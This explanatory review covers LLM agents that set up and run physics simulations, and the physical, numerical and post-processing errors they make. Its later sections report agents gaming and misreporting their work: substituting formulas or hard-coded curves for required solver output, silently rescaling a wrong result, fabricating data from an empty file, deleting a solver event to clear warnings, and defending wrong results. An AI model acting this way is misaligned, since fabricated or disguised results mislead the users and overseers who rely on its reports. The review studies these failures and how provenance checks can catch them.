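The search tool slightly lowered scores on those easier tasks, perhaps because the agent could already search the files by keyword. In an earlier version, the agent had to call a tool to see the summary of GEOS names, and it never did. The summary only helped after it was put permanently in the prompt.

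The most useful part of SIGA depended on the solver. In OpenFOAM, the final check helped most, raising the average score by 0.17. In LAMMPS, the agents nearly always wrote complete scripts, and their errors were in values, units and the order of commands. The summary and the search tool helped most with these scripts. With all four parts of SIGA, the score a language model gave DeepSeek's scripts rose from 4.6 to 7.8 out of 10.

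### How much is left for people

A parser or dry run can report most syntax errors within seconds, so people have little reason to proofread an input file for missing arguments. The main exceptions are formats such as FLUKA's, in which a misplaced number can still be valid input.

It is less clear how well agents can fix these errors. The agents that Kumar and colleagues tested could run the solver and read its messages, yet between 30% and 60% of their failed attempts contained syntax errors, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from such errors only 18% of the time. These agents had no checks or guides made for the solver, which may explain why they did much worse than MOOSEnger at getting files to run. Even MOOSEnger sometimes stops without fixing an error. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, MOOSEnger's final file for a fluid-flow problem gave the name of a function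 where MOOSE requires a number, and MOOSE rejected it.

A syntax error that the agent fails to fix is at least easy to notice, because the solver rejects the file. With stronger models, a larger share of failures are wrong answers from runs that report no errors. In Kumar and colleagues' test, these made up 1% of failures for the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GPT 5.5.

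## How can a simulation run cleanly and still model the wrong thing?

A wrong equation can have a smooth, stable solution. An agent can therefore clear every error message and still leave out a physical effect, enter a speed four times too high or put a reaction on the wrong surface. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He recorded such errors as they came up while one simulation was being built.

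### A reactor model built by a newcomer

The researcher who built the model had a background in electrical engineering and had never used MOOSE or studied fluid mechanics or heat transfer. The task was to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow through a 60 cm tube at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas enters at 300 K and reaches 1,273 K in the heated zone, where methane breaks down on copper foil and deposits its carbon.

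GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code wrote the input files. When the researcher asked for the complete model in a single prompt, neither assistant ever produced a simulation that converged. The researcher then built the model in six stages: the temperature, the methane transport, the gas flow, the effect of heat on the flow, methane transport in the expanding gas, and the reaction on the copper. The researcher set a numerical test for each stage in advance and checked it by a separate calculation. Both assistants went through all six stages twice, once with only the geometry and operating conditions and once with added instructions from the research literature.

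### An equation that makes methane disappear

The main equation error concerned how the gas carries methane along. Let ρ be the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y the fraction of its mass that is methane. The divergence, written ∇·, measures how much more of something flows out of a small region than into it. In a steady flow, as much gas leaves each region as enters it:

∇·(ρu) = 0

The flow carries methane at a rate ρuY. If Y is the same everywhere, it can move outside the divergence:

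∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0

So a uniform mixture stays uniform, as it should when nothing consumes the methane. Without the literature instructions, both assistants chose a MOOSE component designed for fluids of constant density, which leaves out ρ. For a uniform mixture, that gives

∇·(uY) = Y ∇·u

The two forms agree in a fluid of constant density, where ∇·u is zero. But the gas in this furnace expands about fourfold as it heats, so more volume leaves each region than enters it, and ∇·u reaches about 100 per second. The leftover term removes methane from the calculation, much as a chemical reaction would.

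A one-dimensional tube with no diffusion gives a rough estimate of the effect. The wrong equation keeps uY constant along the tube, and the gas speeds up by a factor of 1,273/300, or 4.2, so Y would fall to 24% of its inlet value in the hot zone even if no methane reacted. Diffusion would reduce this drop.

Chiang and He report two versions of the false loss. In one, the methane fraction dipped by less than 1% around the copper, from 0.002500 to 0.002483. In the other, it fell to about 27% of the inlet value across much of the reactor. According to the abstract, the wrong equation caused this larger loss, but according to the results section, the loss appeared after the flow term had been effectively removed to get rid of the dip. The 24% estimate fits the abstract's account better, since diffusion spreads methane out but does not consume it.

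The dip in methane was too large, though the picture looked right because the methane disappeared where a reaction should consume it. At such low pressure, methane diffuses so fast that its concentration should be nearly uniform. In the corrected Claude model, with the reaction switched on, the methane fraction varied only between 0.0024748 and 0.0024750. Even the small false dip was dozens of times larger than that variation.

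A newcomer can find this error by switching off the reaction. The methane should then be uniform throughout the tube, so any dip means the transport is wrong. Correcting the error took more work, because the chosen component had no input for density and one workaround created a 4.4% error in mass conservation. Switching to a different set of MOOSE components, written for gases whose density changes, solved the problem.

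### Missing physics, wrong regions and wrong numbers

Claude also made errors in the reaction stage, where its first version left out two effects even though it had the literature instructions. Graphene grows on bare copper, so the growth rate needs a factor of (1 − θ) to slow growth as the covered fraction θ approaches 1. Hydrogen also etches graphene away, at a rate proportional to θ.

Later versions had different faults. One placed the reaction on a boundary inside the model, where the MOOSE boundary condition Claude had chosen has no effect. The coverage code used the methane fraction at the inlet instead of the fraction next to the copper, so the foil's position made no difference. Claude also entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 and inverted the molar mass in the gas density formula. When the researcher questioned the results, Claude defended them as normal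 chemistry.

GPT's most persistent error was the speed of the gas at the inlet, which takes only a few lines to calculate. The total flow was 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute. This unit gives the volume that the gas would fill under standard conditions, here 273.15 K and 760 Torr. At the reactor's pressure of 0.8 Torr (800 mTorr) and the inlet temperature of 300 K, the same gas fills far more space:

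100.5 × (760/0.8) × (300/273.15) ≈ 104,900 cm³/min ≈ 1,748 cm³/s

The tube is 2.54 cm wide, so its cross-section is π × 1.27² ≈ 5.07 cm². Dividing the flow by this area gives 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

GPT's input file set the gas speed to 14.6 m/s. The paper gives no reason, but the same calculation gives 14.6 m/s at 1,273 K. GPT may therefore have used the furnace temperature for gas that had not yet entered the furnace. The simulation would then have heated this gas and sped it up again, to about 62 m/s.

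The stage's test missed the error because it compared the speed at the centre of the tube with the speed at the inlet. That ratio should be 2 whether the gas enters at 3.45 m/s or 14.6 m/s, just as a mass-balance check on injected carbon dioxide passes at any injection rate. The test itself may also have been wrong, since 2 is the correct ratio for a round tube, but the flat two-dimensional channel described in the paper should give 1.5. The wrong speed remained through thirteen more prompts, and nobody noticed it until the final stage.

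Chiang and He sort the failures into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | GPT left the copper foil out of the model |
| Missing physics | No etching by hydrogen |
| Wrong use of a MOOSE component | Giving a density to a component that doesn't accept one |
| Form of the equation | Methane transport without the density |
| Units and parameters | 12 kg/mol for carbon |
| Numerical stability | A calculation that let coverage exceed 100% |
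| Links between parts of the model | Coverage that ignored the local methane level |
| Mistaken validation | A physical explanation that defends a wrong result |

Some of these failures are easy to notice. MOOSE rejects an unknown parameter, for example, and coverage above 100% is obviously impossible. But the missing foil went unnoticed until the stage that coupled heat and flow, when the gas speed lacked the two expected peaks on either side of the foil.

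### What instructions from the literature changed

For the second pass, the researcher turned published knowledge into direct requirements. For example, the model had to use ∇·(ρuY) for methane transport, have hydrogen both help the growth and etch the graphene, and compute coverage with an equation that keeps it between 0 and 1. The assistants followed these requirements more reliably than they followed the same facts given as background.

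With the literature, GPT needed 2 prompts for the final stage instead of 23 (91% fewer), and Claude needed 4 instead of 11 (64% fewer). Prompt counts for the earlier stages changed much less. But the same kinds of failure recurred. GPT again left out the copper foil, and Claude left the density out of the diffusion term despite being told to use the conservative equation. Both assistants also made other unit and density errors and explained away the results.

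The savings came partly from the researcher telling the assistants the answer, because the transport requirement rules out the main equation error by name. Someone who doesn't yet know which mistake to expect can't write such a precise instruction. The same researcher also worked through every version, so practice may have contributed to the savings.

The percentages come from one operator and one reactor, so they are weak evidence about other projects. In the run without literature, the version of GPT changed at the fourteenth prompt of the final stage. The operator classified the failures without an independent reviewer. The corrected model follows the intended equations, but the growth rates were never calibrated against measurements, so it can't yet predict how fast graphene grows in the real furnace.

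### Choosing the wrong physical model

In fluid dynamics, the agent often has to choose between families of equations. A compressible solver lets the density of the gas change with pressure, which matters in a fast nozzle flow, while an incompressible solver holds it fixed. OpenFOAM uses some of the same setting names for both. For example, its totalPressure inlet condition works in either kind of flow but needs extra gas properties in compressible flow. A search for similar wording can therefore retrieve settings for the wrong kind of flow.

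Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PhyNiKCE*, built a search that uses physical labels instead. It first looks for OpenFOAM tutorials with both the requested solver and the requested turbulence model, which approximates the effect of swirling motion too small to simulate directly. If no tutorial has both, it looks for one with the same solver, and then for one with the same turbulence model and treatment of compressibility. It drops the compressibility requirement only if these searches fail.

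Researchers tested the system with Gemini 2.5 models on an aircraft wing section and a nozzle, with 100 runs for each version. With the new search, 81% of the simulations ran for at least ten steps, but only 51% gave results that were physically valid and matched the specifications in the source papers. With an earlier design, the figures were 42% and 26%. Some of the inaccurate runs may have crashed after those ten steps. Accuracy was 62% for the incompressible wing and 40% for the compressible nozzle.

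A correct setup can still give a poor prediction. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the agent correctly set up the k-ε turbulence model for a wing tilted at 15° to the flow. The simulation converged, but its pressures differed from the measured ones because k-ε is bad at predicting where air separates from a wing's surface. As with the TIP3P water model, the agent had followed the request, but the result failed validation.

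Density functional theory, a method for calculating how electrons behave in molecules and solids, has settings whose meaning depends on the code that runs it. For many metal compounds, researchers add a correction of strength U for electrons that stay close to the metal atoms. Codes use different functions to pick out these electrons, so the same U can have different effects in different codes. *Grounded autonomous research* (2026) describes an agent pipeline for computational physics with a rule against copying U from a paper that used another code. The agent has to calculate U in its own code, find the value that reproduces a key result from the paper, and compare the two. A reviewer who only compared the input file with the paper would prefer the copied value.

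An agent can also get the correction right but omit a setting that goes with it. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in materials science, agents based on DeepSeek and Gemini had to prepare a calculation for chromium nitride in the solver VASP. Both left out LASPH, a setting that accounts for the non-spherical shape of the electron density near each atom, so comparing their inputs would not have revealed the omission.

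In quantum chemistry, even the right equations can lead to the wrong state of the molecule. The solver adjusts the electrons until their arrangement is consistent with the forces it produces, but more than one arrangement can meet this condition. *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026) therefore gives its agent rules for calculations that converge on an unintended spin state or put electrons in the wrong orbitals. The agent must inspect the orbitals and compare them with published results before accepting the answer.

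### When the request leaves something out

In all these cases, somebody has decided what the simulation should represent, but often the request doesn't say. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a one-line request to model a cube under compression along one axis in the stress-analysis program Abaqus. The language model returned a 193-line script straight away. The script assumed a 10 mm cube with the stiffness of steel and compressed it by 0.5 mm.

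The script also fixed the bottom face in every direction. This stops the base from spreading sideways, so the cube bulges and the stress inside is uneven. If the base could slide, the stress would be uniform. Either might be what the user wanted, and Abaqus would solve both without reporting an error.

In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ask about such gaps. They made 1,142 test cases by taking complete problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and differential equations, then removing information or adding contradictions by hand. One case might leave out the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Flow past a cylinder has a steady wake when this number is below about 47 and sheds vortices when it is higher.

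Five models could ask a simulated user one question at a time, for up to eleven turns, before writing a final specification. Their instructions were to look for missing information and contradictions. A case counted as a success only if the model raised every planted problem with the user and the final specification was correct. When information was missing, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 52.7% of cases overall but only about 29% in fluid mechanics. The models did worst on numerical settings and the choice of solver.

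Models sometimes repaired a contradictory request without telling the user, so the user didn't know there was a decision to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a correct specification for 31.5% of the contradictory requests about differential equations, but it raised the contradiction with the user in none of them.

The test has some weaknesses. The models it tested are no longer the latest. Another language model scored the results, and it agreed with human raters in only 71% of cases when judging whether the tested model had raised the problem with the user. The simulated user had a complete specification to answer from, but real users may not know which solver tolerance they need, so asking them more questions won't always help.

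One alternative is for the agent to infer missing details and log its assumptions. *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*, by Park, Moon and Ryu, describes a system called MCP-SIM whose "Input Clarifier" does this for geometry, equations, materials and boundary conditions, without asking the user. In a test with twelve tasks, GPT-4 alone solved six, GPT-4 with the clarifier solved eight, and the full system solved all twelve.

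The hardest of these tasks asked, in a single sentence, for a simulation of a crack spreading through a square with a circle in the middle. MCP-SIM chose the fracture model, the material constants and how the square was held, and after ten rounds of repair its crack resembled one from a published study. This shows that MCP-SIM can turn a vague request into a working simulation. But many different simulations would fit the request, and a plausible crack doesn't show that MCP-SIM ran the one the user had in mind, so the user still needs to read the log.

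When MarkovSim, an agent built by Lei and colleagues, receives the cube request, it asks the engineer for the size, material and load, and whether the base should be free to spread sideways. The engineer must approve the specification and then a plan before the agent builds anything. The agent can also ask questions later, because some only come up during the work.

MarkovSim reached an answer within 10% of the reference in 16 of 18 runs on six standard problems. A more capable language model stood in for the engineer and reviewed the work 134 times across those runs. It approved the work in four out of five reviews and made 27 corrections. All 27 concerned what the simulation should represent, such as the direction of a load or a shape shown in a drawing, rather than the Abaqus code. This is further evidence that engineers can leave the syntax to software, though no human engineer took part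 and MarkovSim wasn't compared with a version that ran without these reviews.

Even after a specification is approved, later steps can introduce errors in what the numbers mean. In one of the two failed runs, different steps used inconsistent units. The steps passed their own checks, and the mismatch became apparent only when the agent extracted the result. By then it affected nearly the whole model, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer.

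*DED-Agent* (2026), a system that simulates the temperature of metal parts during 3D printing, fills in missing values from a materials database or documented defaults and marks each one as an assumption. If a value such as the position of a temperature sensor has no safe default, the system asks the user before running anything.

This is a sensible way to divide the gaps, because only the user knows where the sensor is. The agent can check many numerical settings itself by halving the time step or refining the mesh and seeing whether the answer changes, but it can't use such a test to find out whether the user wanted the base of the cube to slide.

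## What happens when a run fails and the agent tries to fix it?

The repair loop lets an agent recover from a faulty first draft. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test of agents that operate scientific software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, includes an example in OpenFOAM. Working from memory, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files for turbulent flow over a flat plate. Short trial runs revealed that two files had names from a different distribution of OpenFOAM and one boundary was of the wrong type. The agent fixed the three faults one at a time and then produced a correct solution.

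### How much the repair loop helps

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the repair loop helps. In the Foam-Agent system, one agent plans the OpenFOAM files, another writes them, and a third runs the solver. If the run fails, a reviewer agent diagnoses the error and proposes corrections, for up to ten rounds.

In a test on 110 OpenFOAM cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 45% and 57% of the cases ran without the reviewer, depending on the other settings, and between 86% and 88% ran with it. The reviewer averaged fewer than two rounds per case and increased the amount of text the system processed by only 6% to 26%. It also made up for weaker first drafts. Accounting for how the files depend on one another raised the share of cases that ran by 8 to 12 percentage points without the reviewer, but by only about 2 points with it.

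A case counted as a success if it ran, even if its results were wrong. The gain from adding the reviewer seems to depend on how well the model can diagnose errors. With GPT-4o, 59.1% of the cases ran in the full system, compared with 45.5% in a similar version without the reviewer.

Both models are now old. In *OSWorld-Science*, twelve newer models each attempted 14 OpenFOAM problems, and 26 of the 168 runs ended with a start-up error that the agent had not fixed. The four models that did best on these problems, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had none of these failures. The weaker models often kept rereading files until they ran out of steps, or made a last correction and never restarted the solver.

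Repair is harder when the solver gives an impossible result instead of an error message. In one *OSWorld-Science* task, the agent had to calculate the drag on a cylinder with the commercial code Ansys Fluent. It then had to run Fluent's adjoint solver, which calculates how the drag would respond to small changes in the set-up, and report how many iterations the solver needed. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra both failed to select the cylinder's wall in a dialog, so Fluent gave a drag of 0 newtons.

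Kimi K3 took the zero drag as a sign that the wall wasn't selected. It corrected the setting and got a drag of 1,271.7 N and the right count, 27 iterations. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that a drag of zero was not credible but that the setting was correct, and it looked for the fault in the flow data. It then ran the adjoint solver with the wall still unselected. The solver had no drag to work with and stopped after one iteration, so the agent reported a count of 1.

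### How a repair can damage the simulation

An agent can make an error message disappear by correcting the fault or by deleting whatever caused the message, and the solver can exit cleanly in either case.

A GEOS input file lists events that tell the program when to call the solver and when to save results. In one run by Taverniers and colleagues, the language model rewrote the whole file to clear warnings about events and left out the event that called the solver, so the simulation took no time steps.

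That failure is easy to notice because there are no results. A repair that only weakens the physics is harder to notice. The large false loss of methane in the graphene reactor may have come from such a repair. Changing numerical settings can do similar harm. When Taverniers and colleagues deliberately made the first time step of a simulation a thousand times longer and switched off a numerical safeguard, the simulation still finished and passed its physics checks, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%.

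### Controlled local repair

After losing the solver event, Taverniers and colleagues restricted what the model may change. The strictest rules apply to input files that the user supplies:

1. Software picks out the error messages and the log lines around them. If it has a ready-made correction for the error, it applies that.
2. Otherwise, the language model receives the user's request, the current input file and the log excerpts, and proposes one local edit. It has to name the exact attribute or element to change, and it can delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it.
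3. Software makes the edit on a copy of the file. It checks the copy against the schema and the physical limits, and checks that no required content has gone missing. If the copy fails, the current file stays as it is.
4. If the copy passes, GEOS runs it. If the same failure recurs in the same place, the model may not try the same edit again.
5. The loop stops after at most 20 attempts, or earlier if it is making no progress, and a person reviews the problem.

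If the run finishes but its results fail a later check, the model gets up to two more attempts. If that check gives only a warning or lacks the data it needs, the system rejects the result without starting a repair.

The rules are looser when the model wrote the input file. The model can return a revised file, and software checks that it still has the required main sections, the types of solver and initial condition, and at least some of the well regions. Individual events aren't on this list, so the check might not prevent a repeat of the original accident. A later check on how much time the simulation covered should catch it. The model can also change values, so the other checks on the input and the results have to run again after each repair.

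Taverniers and colleagues tested local repair by planting three defects in working input files for simulations of carbon dioxide storage. They broke a reference to a well's controls, deleted a table that describes how easily gas moves through wet rock, and broke a reference to the solver for the rock's deformation. They ran one copy of each defective file with repair switched off and another with it on.

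All three simulations stopped without repair, but with repair switched on, the model fixed each defect with a single edit and the results passed every check. After the model restored the reference to the deformation solver, the pressures, stresses and displacements matched those from the undamaged file in all 495 comparisons. The undamaged files also ran correctly with repair switched on, and the model did not edit them.

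So the procedure can correct a small fault without harming the rest of the file. The test doesn't measure how often the procedure would succeed on other faults, because the researchers chose defects that suited repairs their system could already make. The defects were also convenient because each one stopped the solver and had a clear correction. For example, the user's request contained the values for the deleted table.

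In a separate test, ordinary code prepared the input files thoroughly, and all 20 simulations ran on the first attempt, so the repair loop wasn't needed. Where developers can write rules for the input, preventing errors is safer than having a model repair them.

### When the agent replaces the simulation

Sometimes an agent gives up on the simulation and produces the requested files another way. *PRBench* contains several examples. In this benchmark, agents must reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers, from fields such as plasma physics and quantum optics. The agent receives a paper and a list of required outputs, and has to write the simulation code itself. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, and a grading agent compares the new code and data with theirs.

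Data accuracy makes up 60% of the score and the code 30%. The remaining 10% is for understanding the method and producing all the required files. The best agent in March 2026 was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 34% overall. It scored 92% for producing the files and 78% for understanding the method, but only 43% for the code and 21% for the data. The other five agent-model combinations scored between 18% and 29% overall. No agent scored above 90% on all four parts of any task. These models are several releases old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

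In several tasks, the agent's code crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the output files with fixed values, simplified formulas or hand-fitted curves instead of finding the cause.

One of these tasks called for the density matrix renormalization group, a method for finding the lowest-energy state of a chain of quantum particles. The method builds up the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to refine the answer. The agent wrote code for both stages, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The plotting scripts drew exponential decay formulas with hard-coded decay constants instead of using the simulation, although the instructions explicitly forbade hard-coded output. In several figures, the data were wrong by orders of magnitude.

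*PRBench* does not report how often this happened, but *OSWorld-Science* does for fluid dynamics. In 4 of its 168 OpenFOAM runs, the agent delivered values from a formula or a small program it had written instead of the required OpenFOAM solution. Three of these runs used GPT-5.6 Luna and one used GPT-5.6 Terra.

Two of the four runs concerned a fluid between two rotating cylinders, which has a textbook solution. At a distance r from the axis, the fluid's speed is

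u = Ar + B/r

where A and B depend on the size and speed of the cylinders. *OSWorld-Science* does not specify which runs used a formula and which used the agent's own program. For a flow like this, the formula is more accurate than the simulation, so it may seem a harmless substitute. But engineers often simulate such flows to find out how far the solver's answer is from the formula. If the agent submits the formula as the simulation result, the two will always agree and the test is worthless.

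In two runs of the Fluent tasks, an agent called Qwen-CUA reported invented values as finished work. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna used a formula for heat conduction in a slab, although the instructions forbade it. Its values differed from the solver's by at most 0.003%. The test allowed an error of 0.1%, so the run got full marks.

GPT-5.6 Luna also altered a result to make it look reasonable. Its simulation of flow through a channel gave a peak speed of 16.2 m/s, which is impossible for air or water that enters at 1 m/s and flows smoothly. The agent had probably typed an inlet speed of 11 m/s. It divided the peak speed by ten instead of correcting the inlet speed. The new value, 1.62 m/s, is close to the theoretical prediction for such a channel, about 1.5 m/s, which made the error harder to notice.

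An agent can also invent results when an input is missing. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, for instance because a data file was empty. An agent could finish with the command "done" or "quit", and the right answer was to quit and explain why. The tasks come from many fields, so they are only indirect evidence about simulation.

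Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, or 16%. The same test's higher figure of 34% also includes poor work that involved no misconduct. In the three tasks with missing data, every model made up data, though some disclosed it. In one of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a file of machine-sensor readings that had column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file. It did not disclose that it had invented the data.

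### Behaviour and intent

The files and logs from these tests show that some numbers did not come from the required computation, but the reason is much less clear. *PRBench* explains this as "instruction drift", in which a rule from the start of a long session gradually loses its influence. This is plausible, but the evidence shows only that agents broke the rule. A direct test would be to repeat the rule late in the session and check whether the agents then follow it.

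Yang and colleagues tested whether pressure to complete the task causes fabrication by removing that pressure from the prompt. The models made up data just as often but disclosed it more, so undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models have never learned to refuse impossible tasks, but confirming this would require a training experiment.

A false report can also come from confusion. In a speech-analysis task in *OSWorld-Science*, MiniMax M3 opened a code editor by mistake. The editor stayed on the screen for more than 25 steps while the agent described labelling the recording and saving the file. It then reported that the task was complete. This looks more like losing track of the screen than an attempt to deceive. A pipeline can check where a number came from without knowing whether the agent meant to deceive.

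### Checking that the solver produced the result

An answer that matches the expected value may not have come from the simulation, even if the log shows the solver running. Every successful Fluent run in *OSWorld-Science* opened Fluent, but one took its answer from the formula for the slab.

The log has to connect the run to the reported number. For example, software outside the agent's control could start the solver and record a digital fingerprint of the input and output files. The post-processing code would then accept only files with a recorded fingerprint. The log also needs to show where each input value came from. Taverniers and colleagues keep the request, the input files, the repair history and the solver logs, but they don't yet link every input value to its origin, so a reviewer can't always tell whether a value came from the user or from the model.

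Another check is to rerun the work from the solver onward. Rerunning only the figure scripts from the quantum-chain task would reproduce the same invented curves. It would be more useful to delete the simulation's output before running those scripts. If a script can still draw its figure, the figure doesn't depend on the simulation.

For steady flows, the grader in *OSWorld-Science* restarts OpenFOAM from the values the agent delivered. If these are OpenFOAM's converged solution, another iteration barely changes them. Values computed from a formula usually change more, because the solver's answer on a finite mesh differs slightly from the exact one. The test also rejected a correct solution that an agent had rounded to six digits, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the agent made up the values.

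Agents also need an acceptable way to report failure. A "quit" command alone is not enough, since the agents that Yang and colleagues tested had one. The prompt and the scoring should both make clear that an honest failure is a valid outcome. In the OpenFOAM tasks of *OSWorld-Science*, a run could earn partial credit for wrong numbers in the right format but earned zero if it delivered nothing.

Some requests should go to a person before the agent writes anything. In the version of GEOS that Taverniers and colleagues used, a simulation crashes if it combines one type of well with faults that GEOS creates at the start of the run. Removing the step that creates the faults clears the error, so a repair loop could get the simulation to run by dropping something the user asked for. When a test request required both, the system detected the conflict and sent the request for human review. It could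 do this only because its developers already knew about it.

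## What goes wrong between the solver's output and the reported number?

Mistakes in post-processing can make the reported number wrong even when the simulation is correct. The agent has to pick out the right data, calculate a result from them and copy it into a report. The solver has finished by then, so it can't catch mistakes in these steps.

Kumar and colleagues sorted their 200 molecular-dynamics problems largely by how much post-processing the answer needs. The best agent solved 69% of the problems whose answers LAMMPS or GROMACS prints almost directly, such as a temperature or a pressure, but only 30% of those that need substantial further analysis, such as counting hydrogen bonds. The two groups may differ in other ways, so post-processing may not explain the whole gap. By contrast, four PhD students and a master's student simulated 50 systems between them, and all 95 quantities they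 reported matched the reference values.

### Subtracting the wrong motion

Park and colleagues tested whether Paimon's LAMMPS agent, running on GPT-5-mini, could choose the right analysis commands. One task was to record the mean squared displacement of lithium ions in a liquid electrolyte, whose slope gives the diffusion coefficient. They collected 100 scripts from each version of the agent. The basic version, which could search the LAMMPS manual, wrote scripts with valid syntax, but only 1% were correct.

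Every failed script misused an option called "com", short for centre of mass. The liquid as a whole can drift during a simulation, and this drift isn't diffusion, so the task told the agent to remove the momentum of the whole system. The agent seems to have switched on "com" in the displacement command because of this instruction. But the option subtracts the drift of the selected group of atoms, as the manual page for a closely related LAMMPS command, *compute msd/nongauss*, explains. The selected group here was the lithium ions.

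The centre of mass of the lithium ions moves even when the liquid isn't drifting, because the ions' random steps don't cancel exactly. If N ions move independently, the mean squared displacement of their centre of mass is 1/N of a single ion's. Subtracting this motion leaves

6D′t = 6Dt (1 − 1/N)

so the reported diffusion coefficient D′ is too low by a fraction 1/N. With one mole of salt per kilogram of diethyl carbonate, a box of about 1,000 atoms holds only six or so lithium ions, and the result would be about a sixth too low. The points still lie on a straight line, so a test of how well the line fits would pass.

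In the LAMMPS mailing-list thread *compute msd for single oxygen atom in metal surface*, a user applied the option that subtracts centre-of-mass motion to one oxygen atom. The error was obvious because the displacement was zero throughout, since a single atom is its own centre of mass. With a group of oxygen atoms, the option turned an erratic curve into a normal-looking one, and the user asked whether the result was usable. A respondent warned that a graph can look as expected and "still be very wrong".

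Park and colleagues then added an annotator, a second language model that marks the parts of each manual page most relevant to the task. The share of correct scripts rose from 1% to 66%. The annotator ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the agent's, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5's own knowledge of LAMMPS.

### Counting kinetic energy three times

Another task was to prepare a calculation of how well a material conducts heat. The Green–Kubo method gets this from the small fluctuations of the heat flux J in a material at a steady temperature. LAMMPS builds the flux from the atoms:

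J = (1/V) [Σ eᵢvᵢ − Σ Sᵢvᵢ]

Here V is the volume, eᵢ is the kinetic plus potential energy of atom i, vᵢ is its velocity, and Sᵢ is its stress. The first sum is the energy that atoms carry as they move. The second should be the energy they pass on through the forces between them.

By default, however, the stress that LAMMPS computes also includes a part from the atoms' motion. The LAMMPS manual page *compute heat/flux command* tells users to leave this part out by adding the keyword "virial". Without the keyword, the second sum gains mv² × v for each atom of mass m, which is twice the atom's kinetic energy times its velocity. The first sum already includes the kinetic energy once, so the kinetic energy is counted three times.

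The extra term has the right units and fluctuates around zero like the rest of the flux. LAMMPS therefore prints a normal-looking series of values, and the Green–Kubo formula turns it into a conductivity. The basic agent wrote a correct script 42% of the time, and when it failed, it had usually left out "virial". The annotator raised this success rate to 72%, and another language model that reviewed the scripts raised it to 95%. People have made the same mistake. The example in the LAMMPS manual lacked the keyword until users pointed this out in the thread *formulation of heat current and usage of per atom stress*.

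### Misread files, units and time windows

In the full Paimon pipeline, one agent runs LAMMPS and another analyses the output. In some tests, the second agent misread the LAMMPS log while looking for the snapshot of average density needed to start the final run, and chose the wrong snapshot without noticing.

An agent can easily open the wrong snapshot when the log and the snapshots are written at different intervals. Suppose LAMMPS saves a snapshot every 10 steps but writes a log line only every 1,000. Line 300 of the log then corresponds to snapshot 30,000, and an agent that assumes one line per snapshot will open snapshot 300. It will probably find a liquid with a plausible density, but the final run keeps the volume fixed, so the wrong density affects the whole measurement.

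Atom positions can cause similar confusion. A simulation box usually repeats in every direction, so an atom that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. Some files give the atom's position inside the box, while others give a continuous position that includes its travel through neighboring copies of the box. If a program expects continuous positions but gets positions inside the box, atoms seem to jump to the opposite side whenever they cross an edge, and the program underestimates how far they diffuse.

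Park and colleagues responded with a "file contract". Each agent stores its results with the conventions needed to read them, such as how the file records positions, and the next agent reads both. Handoff errors then disappeared from tests of the step where the agent chooses the snapshot.

When Park and colleagues gave the whole job to a single agent, one wrong unit conversion produced a physically impossible diffusion coefficient. A smaller error would be harder to notice. For example, using the two-dimensional formula, 4Dt, instead of 6Dt makes the answer only 50% too high. Before Park and colleagues added the reviewing model to the full pipeline, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last step gave a diffusion coefficient that was wrong but plausible, within a factor of two of the reference.

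The agent also has to choose which part of the data to fit. At short times, the ions are still rattling among their neighbours and haven't begun to diffuse normally. At long times, there are few independent stretches of data to average over. Paimon's written procedure therefore fits the line between 10% and 67% of the simulated time. When the fit fell just short of the required R² in full runs, the agent followed its instructions and extended the simulation in three cases, reported the number with a warning in three others, and reported it without a warning in one. It cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation, so that wording may have influenced what it did.

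Even a simple average over a map can be wrong if the code doesn't account for area. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which discusses agents in the Earth sciences, proposes a linter for errors like this in analysis code. On an ordinary latitude–longitude grid, a third of the rows are at latitudes above 60° north or south, but they cover only 13% of the Earth's surface. An unweighted average gives these cold regions too much weight, so the global temperature comes out too low.

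Another error is to treat the code for a missing value as data. If a file marks a missing temperature as −9999, one missing value among 10,000 readings of about 15°C lowers the average by 1°C.

### Results from an earlier run

Each rerun leaves another set of files. If an agent corrects an input and reruns the solver but doesn't redraw a figure, the report will mix old results with new ones, and both may look reasonable.

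One precaution is to keep each run's files separate. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent that gives each MOOSE run its own timestamped folder, containing the input, the results, the log and details such as the random seed. This stops a new run from overwriting an old one, but the agent can still take a number from the wrong folder. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on battery electrolytes, therefore requires a record that links each reported result to its final run and includes any restarts and abandoned attempts.

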